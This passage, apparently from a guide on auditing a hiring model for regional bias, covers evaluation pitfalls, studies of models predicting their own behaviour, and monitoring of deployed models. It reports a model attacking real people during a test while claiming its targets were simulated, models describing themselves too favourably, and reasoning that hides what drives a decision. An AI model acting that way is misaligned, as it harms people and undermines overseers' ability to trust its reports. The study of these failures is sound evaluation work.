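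Some models will suspect a test anyway, but AISI's investigation of a security incident gives developers a reason not to excuse a bad result on those grounds. During a test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task. Using simulated repetitions, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often justified such attacks with bad arguments that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. In a hiring audit, a developer should likewise count the rejection of a northerner even if the model wrote that the applicant was probably fictional.

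### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for a model before training and four possible results afterwards. The developer trained the model on resumes and held out grant decisions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap favours southerners. The limit is one point in either direction, and each gap has a margin of half a point.

| Result | What the model says about region | Resume gap | Grant gap |
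|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | It makes no difference | +4.0 | +3.2 |
| Real success | It makes no difference | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Hidden bias | It makes no difference | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| Honest admission without correction | I slightly favour southerners | +3.9 | +3.2 |
| Overcorrection | It makes no difference | −3.6 | −2.4 |

On resumes alone, a model that still has a hidden bias looks slightly better than one whose training worked, and only the held-out task can distinguish the two. Hidden bias may also do more harm than the original problem, because resume results that show no bias give people a reason to trust the model with grants.

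The admission makes the model's statement accurate but does not help northerners. Overcorrection would pass a test that checks only whether the model still favours southerners. It would also look like a small improvement to anyone who compared only the size of the gap, not its direction.

A model that rejects everyone can also have a gap near zero. The plan should therefore limit changes in the approval rate, in the model's ability to tell strong applicants from weak ones, and in its scores on unrelated tests. These limits are needed because "no significant drop" is weak evidence that ability was preserved, just as "no significant difference" between regions is weak evidence that the gap has closed.

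The evaluation should count refusals separately for each group. Suppose the trained model refuses to assess 5% of northerners and 1% of southerners, and approves half of the rest in both groups. The approval rates are equal among the resumes it assesses. But only 47.5% of all northerners get an interview, compared with 49.5% of southerners, so a two-point gap remains because of the refusals.

### Asking the model about itself again

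The study by Blandfort and Pawar suggests that asking the trained model whether it still favours southerners would reveal little about what it does, although asking would take much less work.

The nine behavioural evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to users, cheating, lying under pressure and other behaviour. The 12 model entries came from six developers. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

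Each evaluation covers many situations. In one evaluation, a model answers exam questions on different subjects and the user disputes its correct answers. The researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject, and had it predict those rates. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which shows whether the model can predict which subjects it is more likely to give in on. For comparison, they had the model make the same predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

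| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test items | 0.35 |
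| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. Questions about AI agents in general did at least about as well, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Other models' behavior was a far better guide than the model's own answers. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but little knowledge of their own particular tendencies.

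The demographic bias evaluation is the most similar to a hiring audit. When the models were given a description of the evaluation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of −0.11 with their behaviour, and their predictions about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.15. When they were given the exact items, both correlations were 0.26. Behaviour on this evaluation varied considerably between models, so each model had distinctive behaviour that it could have known about.

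Models also tended to describe themselves too favorably. On six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap did not appear in the evaluation of demographic bias. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is less secure than their main findings.

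The most capable models were not clearly better at predicting themselves. Their correlation was 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. The researchers rightly call this "a null rather than evidence of equivalence", since the data would also fit a modest improvement.

A model's statements about itself can be accurate even when the correlation is low. For example, a model that predicts a rate of 0% everywhere scores zero, even if its true rates are all close to 0%. After successful training, the model treats both regions alike, so there is almost no variation left to predict. The developer should then ignore the correlation and compare the size of the gap the model states with that of the measured gap.

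### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, which is a form of explanation training. The models learned to predict how readily they would say yes to different kinds of question, including kinds left out of the training. For example, the correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its behaviour rose from −0.17 to 0.72. This fits the results of Self-CTRL, in which a small model learned to describe imaginary coins left out of its training.

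The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, most of all in Llama 3.3 70B. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour. Developers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training, because comparing new predictions with old measurements could lead them to overestimate how accurately a model predicts its current behaviour.

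The benefits were narrow. All four models got better at predicting their demographic bias, but for three of them part of the gain came from their behaviour becoming more like that of other models, and so easier to predict. Predictions about giving in to users and about ability in different subjects did not improve consistently. A second kind of training taught models to predict a single response to a given prompt. This raised Llama's accuracy at that task from 46% to 74%, but the correlation for its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. A model may therefore be able to predict how it would judge one resume without being able to predict that it rejects northerners more often over a thousand.

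The study compares what models say with what the same models do, but it doesn't measure which groups they prefer, so it doesn't establish leakage. Its lesson for the three-part test is that a self-report is enough for part 1, which concerns only what the model says, but can't replace the measurements in parts 2 and 3.

When asking the trained model about itself again, the developer should also ask the same question about AI agents in general. If the model used to say that neither it nor other AI systems favour southerners, and now says that both do, it may have learned a general statement about AI. A denial is weak evidence that the bias has gone. Models usually describe themselves too favourably, so an admission is worth following up, but training may have taught the model to admit to a bias it no longer has.

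### Checking real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines evidence from fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke failures. Each has limits, but monitoring real use has the advantage that there is no test for the model to recognize.

Williams and colleagues got some of this evidence before release by taking real conversations with an older model, cutting them off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The researchers settled on their measures in advance, used them to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior, and then applied the same measures to real conversations after its release.

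The predictions were useful but imprecise. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Because the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, they had to report that the method did no better, averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, than assuming nothing would change. The study covers forbidden content and misaligned actions, not preferences between groups.

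For a hiring model, real decisions alone are not enough, because northern and southern applicants differ in more than their region. The developer can take a random sample of real requests, with the applicants' consent or with identifying details removed, and run each one twice with only the region changed. This paired test keeps the realistic context. Outside auditors without access to real requests can start from public collections of conversations. For OpenAI's models, these gave less accurate predictions than real requests did, with an average error factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75.

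Reading deployed models' reasoning is an alternative check, but it is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than the team had expected. GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网科技 reports. The best earlier model managed problems of about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, although the tests do not show how often they do this without instructions. A resume decision takes far less thought than a competition problem, so an applicant's region could easily influence the decision without the model mentioning it.

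Sample size limits these checks too. An employer who screens 200 applicants a month, running each one twice, would need almost four years to collect 8,900 pairs. After one month, the margin would be about 3.3 points. The model's developer, or a company that sells screening software to many employers, could collect enough pairs in days. Even a sample of one million conversations would probably miss a problem that occurs once in ten million, so the developer also needs to test for such problems deliberately.
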